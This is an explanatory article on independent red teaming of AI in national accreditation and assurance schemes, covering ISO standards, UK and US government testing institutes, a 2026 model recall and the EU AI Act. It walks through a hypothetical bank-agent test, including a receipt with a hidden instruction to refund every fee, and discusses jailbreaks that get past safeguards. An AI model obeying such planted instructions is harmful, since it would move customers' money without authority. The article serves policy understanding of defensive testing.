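# Independent adversarial testing in national AI assurance and accreditation schemes

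## What adversarial testing is and what it means to accredit a tester

Adversarial testing means trying to make an AI system fail, leak data or break its rules. The people who do it are called a red team, and they often use software that generates attacks. They may test a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, or an AI application, which is a product that a company has built on a model for a particular use. Developers run their own red teams and also bring in external testers, who neither developed nor deployed the system. Governments are interested in the external testers because a developer has a reason to go easy on its own product.

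*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a way for developers and providers to assess their own countermeasures from an attacker's point of view.

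To see how adversarial testing differs from other kinds of checking, suppose a bank has built an agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and can refund small fees. Ordinary quality testing checks that the agent works for customers who behave as the bank expects, for example that it quotes the right fee and sends the refund to the right account. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the bank can put the same thousand questions to two models and pick the better one. The International Organization for Standardization's AI management standard (ISO, 2023) defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. An auditor might ask who approved the agent's launch and what records they kept, without ever using the agent.

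One member of the red team poses as a branch manager who needs a customer's address. Another uploads a receipt with a hidden instruction telling the agent to refund every fee since January. When an attempt fails, the tester studies the refusal and changes the next attempt, a step that a fixed benchmark lacks.

Automation has made these boundaries even less clear. Software can now run thousands of prepared attacks on a model and count the successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how to compare such counts, notes that this blurs the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. It also quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. A company can therefore report that it red-teamed a product whether it hired six specialists for a month or ran a script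 overnight.

Majumdar and colleagues would widen the term in another direction. They regard red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should start before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and they want lawyers, managers and ethicists involved. They complain that current practice has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models, which is a fair complaint about the method's history. But accreditation tends towards the narrow meaning, because an assessor can check whether a laboratory follows a written test method far more easily than whether its staff ask a client good questions. Most of what follows concerns the narrow meaning.

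### One engagement from start to finish

The 2025 edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides the work into three processes: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and developing improvement plans. For that edition, the institute also documented a real exercise on a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The bank's agent probably works in much the same way, so it can illustrate the steps.

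*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, from the newsletter tairc, recommends settling which institutional decision the evidence will support before planning how to break the model. A bank deciding whether to let fifty employees try an AI agent needs a different test from a bank about to open it to every customer. The decision determines the test's scope, which may be the model alone or the whole application, with its filters, its document store and its power to move money. It also determines the attack budget, which is the time, attempts, skill, computing power and access that the testers get. The access can range from full "white box" access to a system's inner workings down to relevant documents alone, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

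The bank and the testers then agree on rules of engagement, the written terms for what the testers may do. These might allow attacks on dummy accounts but not real ones, name the person who can halt the test, and specify what a tester must do after coming across a real customer's data. Cybersecurity firms have worked this way for decades. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a position paper on merging AI red teaming with cybersecurity red teaming, argues that AI red teams should adopt this practice, partly because formal rules make both sides accountable to each other.

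Testers then attack the system, usually working from a catalogue of attack types and harms and trying to cover as much of it as the budget allows. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a public form of red teaming, describes the usual aim as a complete view of a system's "harm surface", though it says the discipline has no coherent underlying theory. For the bank, the catalogue would include instructions hidden in documents, attempts to extract other customers' records, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from causing harm).

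A language model can refuse a request and later comply with the identical request, so testers have to repeat each attempt and record how often it works. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing AI security, cites an earlier finding that most language-model testing frameworks treat each run as an isolated event, even though the models' randomness means that results should be assessed in aggregate.

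Next the testers rate each finding for severity, which depends on how much harm it could do and how easily somebody could repeat it. Ratings for AI systems can surprise people used to ordinary software. A sensible tester would rate the trick with the hidden instruction near the top even if it works only once in fifty tries, because an attacker can easily make fifty tries. A prompt that makes the agent swear at the person typing may rate near the bottom, even though it works every time, because it does little harm.

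The report gives the bank the exact inputs, system version, number of attempts and rating for each failure so that the bank can reproduce it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex (detailed explanation document)* names two separate documents, a report of red teaming results and a final report. A supplement to the guide contains examples of the deliverables.

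AI differs most from conventional security in how flaws are repaired. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which changes the priorities for disclosing and mitigating them. The bank can't rewrite the part of the model that obeys instructions in receipts, because the model has no separate part that does this. It can ask the model's developer for further training, put a filter in front of the agent, or require a human to approve the agent's refunds, which leaves the flaw in place but prevents most of the damage.

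Finally, the testers return to rerun the attacks that worked, along with variations, since a filter that catches one wording may miss a paraphrase. They also check that the repair has not caused new problems, such as making the agent refuse to discuss refunds with honest customers. Majumdar and colleagues treat tracking, prioritising, fixing and verifying as central to the exercise, and call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise". Even a clean retest applies only to the version tested. If the bank swaps in a newer model the following month, much of the evidence no longer applies.

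### The chain of trust

The bank now has a report but may not know whether the testers who wrote it were competent. If they found nothing, the agent may be robust or the testers may be weak, and an outsider can't tell which. Other industries faced this problem long ago with laboratories that test toys, steel or drinking water, and responded by having another body assess the laboratories' competence.

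A national accreditation body is at the top of the arrangement. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the United States has several such bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. Accredited organisations then examine products, processes, people or companies. Some are laboratories, which run tests and report results. Others are certifiers, which issue certification, a statement by an outside body that a product, process, person or management system meets a standard. "Accredited" therefore describes the laboratory or certifier, and "certified" describes what a certifier has found to meet a standard, although marketing material often swaps the words.

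Five standards issued jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are relevant here. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, and an assessor applying it looks at personnel, methods, equipment and the validity of results, as the accreditation body IAS explains in *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*. ISO/IEC 17065 covers the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of bodies that certify products, processes and services, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 17065* adds that some certification schemes include initial testing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the same qualities in bodies that audit and certify management systems (ISO, 2015). ISO/IEC 42001 contains the requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to 17021-1 the requirements for bodies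 that audit companies against 42001 (ISO, 2025).

In January 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) announced that it held a 42001 certificate for its AI management system. The certificate came from Schellman Compliance, a private firm accredited by ANAB. ISO's only role was to write the standard; it does not inspect companies or award certificates, as Anda Bologa wrote in 2026 for the think tank CEPA. The market for these certificates started before ISO published 42006, its rules for the auditors, which came out six months after Anthropic received its certificate.

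UKAS moved more slowly. In September 2025, it had seven certifiers close to accreditation for 42001 work and twelve more at earlier stages. It was carrying out witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, in which its assessors watched a certifier's auditors examine a client. By late November, BSI, the British standards and certification company, had become the first certifier UKAS accredited for this work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

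### Why a 42001 certificate is not evidence of resistance to attack

Bologa counts Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of 42001 certificates. The text of the standard does not support taking such a certificate to mean that somebody attacked the company's models and failed, though a customer could easily read it that way.

A 42001 auditor examines an organisation, which decides what activities the audit will cover by setting the boundaries of its own management system. The organisation also sets its own AI objectives and draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies those it has included or left out. ISO notes that organisations may not need every control in the standard's annex. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls" in *ISO/IEC 42001*,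 a page announcing certification for its cloud platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. ISO says an organisation that conforms can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability" for its role with AI systems.

An auditor can establish that a company assesses risks, assigns people to deal with them and keeps records. This is useful because a company that does none of these things is unlikely to have safe products. But an auditor can confirm that a red-teaming procedure exists, and that staff followed it, without learning whether a capable attacker would get through. Two companies with equally tidy procedures can ship models that differ greatly in how well they resist attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four frontier models under identical conditions. The cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a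 hundredfold, and developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates had models both among those that withstood the attacks and among those that did not.

A buyer who wants evidence about attacks would look to the laboratory branch of the chain, and to ISO/IEC 17025 in particular. The important document there is the scope of accreditation.

### What a scope looks like

A scope of accreditation is the list of specific tests or services for which an organisation has shown competence. Accreditation covers only the work on that list. The accreditation body A2LA defines accreditation as attesting competence "based on a defined scope".

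UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the professional services firm KPMG, for example, covers testing at KPMG's London office and at customers' premises. It lists only one category of product that KPMG may test, "Security of IT Products and Systems", and three documents that govern the work: the National Cyber Security Centre's operational requirements for test laboratories, a 2023 procedure for evaluating commercial security products, and a 2019 methodology for a scheme called CTAS. It lists no tests of AI systems, so if KPMG red-teams a chatbot for a client, this accreditation does not cover that work.

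A newer American example is closer to adversarial testing but doesn't cover AI. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for SolaSec, a security firm in Texas, dates from June 2026 and lists eighteen tests. They include penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) of web applications, mobile applications, cloud services and wireless networks, as well as a phishing exercise and a "Red Team Readiness Exercise". A buyer could see the words "red team" on the certificate and wrongly assume that it covers language models. The test for internet-connected devices follows an outside specification, while the other seventeen are listed with short codes that look like the names of SolaSec's own procedures. ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to use their own procedures, so two accredited laboratories can offer a "web application penetration test" and do different things.

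The same difficulty is worse for AI red teaming, because there is no settled international method for an accreditation scope to cite. ISO published a general specification for testing AI systems, TS 42119-2, in November 2025. A companion on red teaming, TS 42119-7, entered its work programme in April 2025 and is still in development, as is TS 42119-8, on assessing systems that generate text. Accredited AI laboratories do exist for other purposes. GCA Korea's *Second General Meeting of the Industrial Artificial Intelligence International Certification Forum Held* describes a South Korean forum that had designated testing laboratories for six AI-related standards. The first system to gain a certificate was a Hyundai AutoEver system for spotting surface defects. A camera that inspects car parts can be tested against correct answers, whereas an assessor of red teams has to judge how well people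 search for failures that nobody has listed in advance.

### The system, the firm and the individual

A government that wants to give buyers confidence must decide what to vouch for. One option is the system itself. A certificate for the bank's agent would be the most useful option for the bank's customers, who care about the agent and have never heard of the testers. It would also be the hardest to keep valid, because the agent changes with every update and new attacks appear without notice.

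An accreditation scheme can vouch for the testing firm, as Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) does. In August 2026 CREST, an industry body for security companies, launched a private accreditation for firms that test AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). A firm's accreditation remains valid when an AI model changes, but buyers still have to judge how far to rely on a particular report from that firm. The AI Verify Foundation's page on the Singaporean scheme, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

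A scheme can instead vouch for the individual tester. Private exams for this already exist, such as ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)*, which is open to test engineers, data scientists and software developers. But a qualified tester may work for a firm that allows far too little time for the job. Accrediting the firm doesn't ensure that its testers remain skilled, because the expert who impressed the assessors may leave soon afterwards.

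The UK roadmap considers individuals and firms, adds the certification of assurance processes such as bias audits, and places the certification of AI products outside its scope. (Assurance is the British government's umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted for a stated use.)

### How red teaming entered government policy

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to Majumdar and colleagues. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the US government; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute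 (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute issued the first edition of its red-teaming guide in September 2024. *AVISE* says the American order and the European act declare red teaming a necessity for AI systems, which is a generous reading, since the duties in both applied to a small group of very capable models. Neither text created an accredited profession to do the testing.

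Governments and their advisers have since taken four approaches. Some have public institutes test the models, as Britain does with AISI and the United States with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others would require developers to commission tests from independent outsiders. Singapore accredits private testing firms, but the British government thinks the market is too immature for accreditation. Still others want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and internal decisions, with model tests as one part of the evidence. Supporters of these approaches disagree about what a red-team result can show, who should choose, pay and admit the testers, whether accreditation makes testers any better, and what a finding should lead to.

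## The case for testing by government institutes

The British and US governments employ staff at AISI and CAISI to attack frontier models before public release. The first argument for this arrangement is financial independence. Private red teams depend on fees from the companies whose products they attack, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire another team next time. AISI and CAISI staff earn the same salary whether or not a model withstands their attacks.

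Governments also know things that they can't share with most contractors. To test whether a model would help somebody break into a power grid, a tester needs to know how intruders do it, and intelligence agencies hold much of the best information about that. The same is true of chemical and biological weapons, where even writing a good test question can mean writing down something dangerous. An institute with security-cleared staff can build its tests around real threats and tell a developer that its model failed without handing over the whole test.

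A government institute can also compare models from different developers. OpenAI is unlikely to send an unreleased model to Google for testing, but both companies might send one to an institute that competes with neither. A nonprofit can make such comparisons, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, but an institute that had agreements with every developer could make them routinely and before release, when developers can still change the product in response to a bad result.

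Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A red team can measure how many hours of expert work it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but testing cannot determine how many hours are enough. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This is a weaker argument for state testing than the others, since a government could set the limit and leave the testing to somebody else.

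### How AISI and CAISI test a model

No law compels developers to give either institute their models, so testing begins with an agreement. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. AISI also has an agreement with Anthropic. Leading labs have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Access after release is useful because by then thousands of other people have attacked the model, and the developer may have changed its filters in response.

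Anthropic, which went through the testing, gives the most concrete account of it. The company let both institutes evaluate several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it deployed them. These evaluations were in effect a series of retests like the bank's, but they took place before any customer had the model.

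A government wants to know both whether a model's safeguards can be broken and what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. Testers measure what the model can do by giving it tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and counting how many it completes. A weak model may be harmless even with poor safeguards, but a very capable one needs safeguards that hold up against skilled people with plenty of time. In the United States in 2026, CAISI tested safeguards while the National Security Agency (NSA) took charge of measuring hacking ability.

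The findings go to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to launch. Anthropic credits the two institutes with key findings that helped it strengthen its defences. But Anthropic could choose whether to act on them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when a company and the government testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

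Little of this reaches the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements also left out some frontier developers, which weakens the claim that a state tester can compare them all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, a figure they take from a government annual report. Publishing the number but not the vulnerabilities is reasonable, since others could use a published jailbreak. However, outsiders often learn about a government test from the company whose model was tested.

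Both governments and private organisations test models. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours between them red-teaming its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement does not break the hours down by team, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the two governments did. Private and public testers also share tools. AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it, including in the United States. They also describe private organisations, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI, as part of an ecosystem that has grown around the institute.

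### The June order and the recall

The American system grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. An early draft of the government's response would have given officials 90 days with a new model. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. Trump signed a milder order in private on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

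The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials sixty days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the hacking ability of AI models, with the NSA's director deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials had the same deadline to create a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

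The 30 days come before release to those trusted partners, though some summaries describe a review before release to the public. The order is also narrower than the case for state testing would suggest, because the benchmarks cover hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. This part of the order mentions NIST, which houses CAISI, only as a body for the lead agencies to consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless regards the order as this administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

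Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used other means. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

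The department reportedly acted on a tip from Amazon. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Amazon had reported to the administration a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China might get access to the model. Anthropic said that the technique had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities in the demonstration it watched. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It wrote that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with comparable ability.

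The recall was awkward for supporters of state testing because government testers had already spent weeks on Fable 5. Neither they nor anyone else had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most of what the safeguards block. A narrower bypass doesn't contradict that result. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, and that recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about how serious the finding was, and the order didn't specify how serious a finding had to be to justify a recall. Outsiders have to rely mostly on the account of Anthropic, which had a product to defend. The recall did little for security if Amazon's report went no further than the demonstration, but officials may have had good reason to act quickly if it did.

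The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised designated government partners more early access to future models.

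CAISI had a part in the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had built a new classifier that blocks more requests and passes them to another model, Opus 4.8, but also flags more innocent coding work. CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The test presumably made it easier for the government to back down. This may be the episode's best evidence for a state institute. Officials who have pulled a product off the market need someone they trust to tell them when it can go back, and they would have found it harder to trust a contractor or Anthropic.

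### Whether the United States now licenses models

For two weeks it was unclear whether the government had singled Anthropic out. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the treatment of OpenAI that it had not. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

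*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that government officials now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes that give selected organisations early use of powerful models. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

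Officials finished the framework for testing AI models' hacking ability by its August deadline. A White House official told reporters that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration declined to publish the framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

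Adam Conner had already made the licensing argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now acts much like a licensing authority because it decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. On this reading, OpenAI complied in June because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

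The White House describes its framework very differently in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calling it a voluntary collaboration with developers that gives trusted partners secure early access. It stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for releasing a model. It also contrasts this approach with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down" regulation, and promises to work "hand-in-hand" with American industry.

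The recall of Anthropic's models probably doesn't contradict the wording of the June order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The order states that its section on frontier models does not create a licence, and a later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, which include export controls. The White House can therefore truthfully say that it never set up a licensing scheme, even though a developer can reasonably think it needs permission. The developer may even be worse off than under a real licence, which would normally come with a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

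In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and the courts. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order provides the basis for a workable system and regrets that Trump did not make it mandatory. Both articles came out before the recall. Later events perhaps support Heath's view more, because the government proved able to compel a developer and lacked only rules for when to do so. Conner proposes that Congress write those rules. They would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the president would have to disclose the restriction and defend it in court.

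The episode also complicates the claim that state testers have nothing to gain. They may have no commercial stake, but their governments have other interests. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the public could not find out if it did.

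A government is also a customer for AI models. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its job, so an agency that tests models for hacking ability may also want to use that ability. This may make the agency less keen to tell a developer to train the ability away, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

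The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer could decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about every frontier model in federal systems would give foreign spies an obvious target.

### Britain's seventeen days without access

AISI is the stronger example for supporters of state testing. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It has three years of experience, and it belongs to neither of the countries that lead AI development, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think makes it a good honest broker. But it needs the goodwill of American companies, which themselves need the goodwill of the US government.

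In September 2026, Anthropic made its new Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of US organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government made the request because "they're American companies", and that it had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The official added that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners.

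That aim is sensible if a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and banks use, and it would have justified a short delay. But a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release if the developer launches in the meantime. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected the request with these launches and wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

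The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which carried Reuters' account of that story, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. On 9 October, a new presidential task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration had already become less hostile to binding requirements in general.

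AISI got its access back after only seventeen days, but the British government had no legal means of shortening the wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should make itself useful in other ways, for instance by helping British testing firms to become trusted suppliers. The following day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. If Parliament legislated only for access, AISI could insist on seeing a model but could not act on what it found.

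### Whether the law should require testing

Some developers now ask for legislation. When Anthropic lost its models in June, it objected to the process but wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that American law require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier labs, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in development.

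In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually by backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford. He has a point about cost, because Anthropic already has agreements with two government institutes and staff who know how to work with testers, while a new lab would have to start from nothing. But Amodei is asking for rules on frontier labs, and few small companies train frontier models. Anthropic also has a less calculating reason to want a law. It has already been through a recall without one, and a statute with published criteria would protect it from another.

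The objection is stronger against particular terms of a testing law than against mandatory testing itself. If the law let developers choose any tester, incumbents could pick friendly ones. A public institute with its own budget would be harder to capture in that way, although it would still depend on the labs for technical knowledge and many of its recruits.

In Britain, the intelligence services as well as MPs have called for earlier testing. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, urged AI companies worldwide, including those in China, to let independent testers examine each model before launch (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, 2026). Metreweli told the Doha Forum that released models cannot be recalled, and put AISI's funding at 0.004 per cent of global spending on AI (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026).

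Developers can recall a model after release only if they control access to it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June because customers reach it through servers run by the company or its partners. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw it, since anyone can keep a copy. MPs on the business committee single out Chinese developers as the source of a growing number of these models. Testing before release is the last chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model at the source, but AISI has mainly tested models from American labs that chose to cooperate.

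The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing in an interview with the BBC. He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier AI development and that a British law could leave the country without access to new models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), Constantin quotes him as saying that such a law was "not something any one country could pass". His position conflicts with the committee's but is compatible with that of Metreweli, who had asked developers to cooperate and had not proposed a statute.

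A developer that finds a British test too slow or too intrusive could launch everywhere else first, and British companies would have to wait. The European Union has legislated, but it has a much larger market to withhold. September's events both support and weaken Reynolds's argument. Britain lost its early access without having passed any law, so keeping the arrangement voluntary did not protect that access.

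A statute might not have protected it either. Anthropic would have faced a US request to hold back a model and a UK legal duty to hand it over. It would probably have sided with the US government, which had forced it to switch off its two best models three months earlier.

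## The case for making developers commission independent tests

A government can require a test without running it. Drug companies, for example, pay for the clinical trials of their own medicines, and regulators review the data before a drug can go on sale. Supporters of a similar rule for AI want the law to make developers hire outside red teams and hand over the evidence.

The main attraction of this requirement is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. AISI depends on developers' goodwill and lost its access for seventeen days. If the law requires evidence, a developer that wants customers in a country must produce it, whatever its relationship with officials there. The duty also puts the cost of testing on the company that creates the risk and profits from the product. A regulator that mostly reads other people's results needs fewer specialists than a state institute that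 has to attack every important model itself and compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

Developers can also hire different testers for different dangers, such as virologists for one model evaluation and penetration testers for the next. The tests also leave a written record, so if a model causes harm, the regulator can compare what the developer knew at launch with what it reported.

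All of this depends on whether the regulator can tell a hard test from an easy one, which takes much of the same expertise as running the test. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach and has had to face that problem.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Systemic risks are those that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

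The article does not mention outside testers. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the EU AI Act, allows either internal or independent external testing. A developer could therefore meet the article's requirement with its own red team.

The requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show they comply by other suitable means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, but Meta refused.

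The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which independent experts drafted. Both a signatory's own staff and qualified external evaluators must test its model. An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models, so excellent jailbreakers who know no biology could not run the biological tests alone. The evaluator also needs procedures for keeping information secure and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. These conditions do not require accreditation or specify who pays.

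The Code's rules on access are more demanding. Outside evaluators have often had little more access than a customer. They can use all their time and resources trying to get past the filters and never learn what the model would do for somebody who succeeded. Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access for each test. Where appropriate, this includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about the training data and the results of earlier evaluations, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and help from engineers when software bugs make a model look weaker than it is.

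Evaluators also need time. For most risks and methods, the European Code gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as a rough minimum for designing a test, running it and analysing the results. The 30 days in the American order is a similar period, but it is a maximum.

### When a developer may do without outsiders

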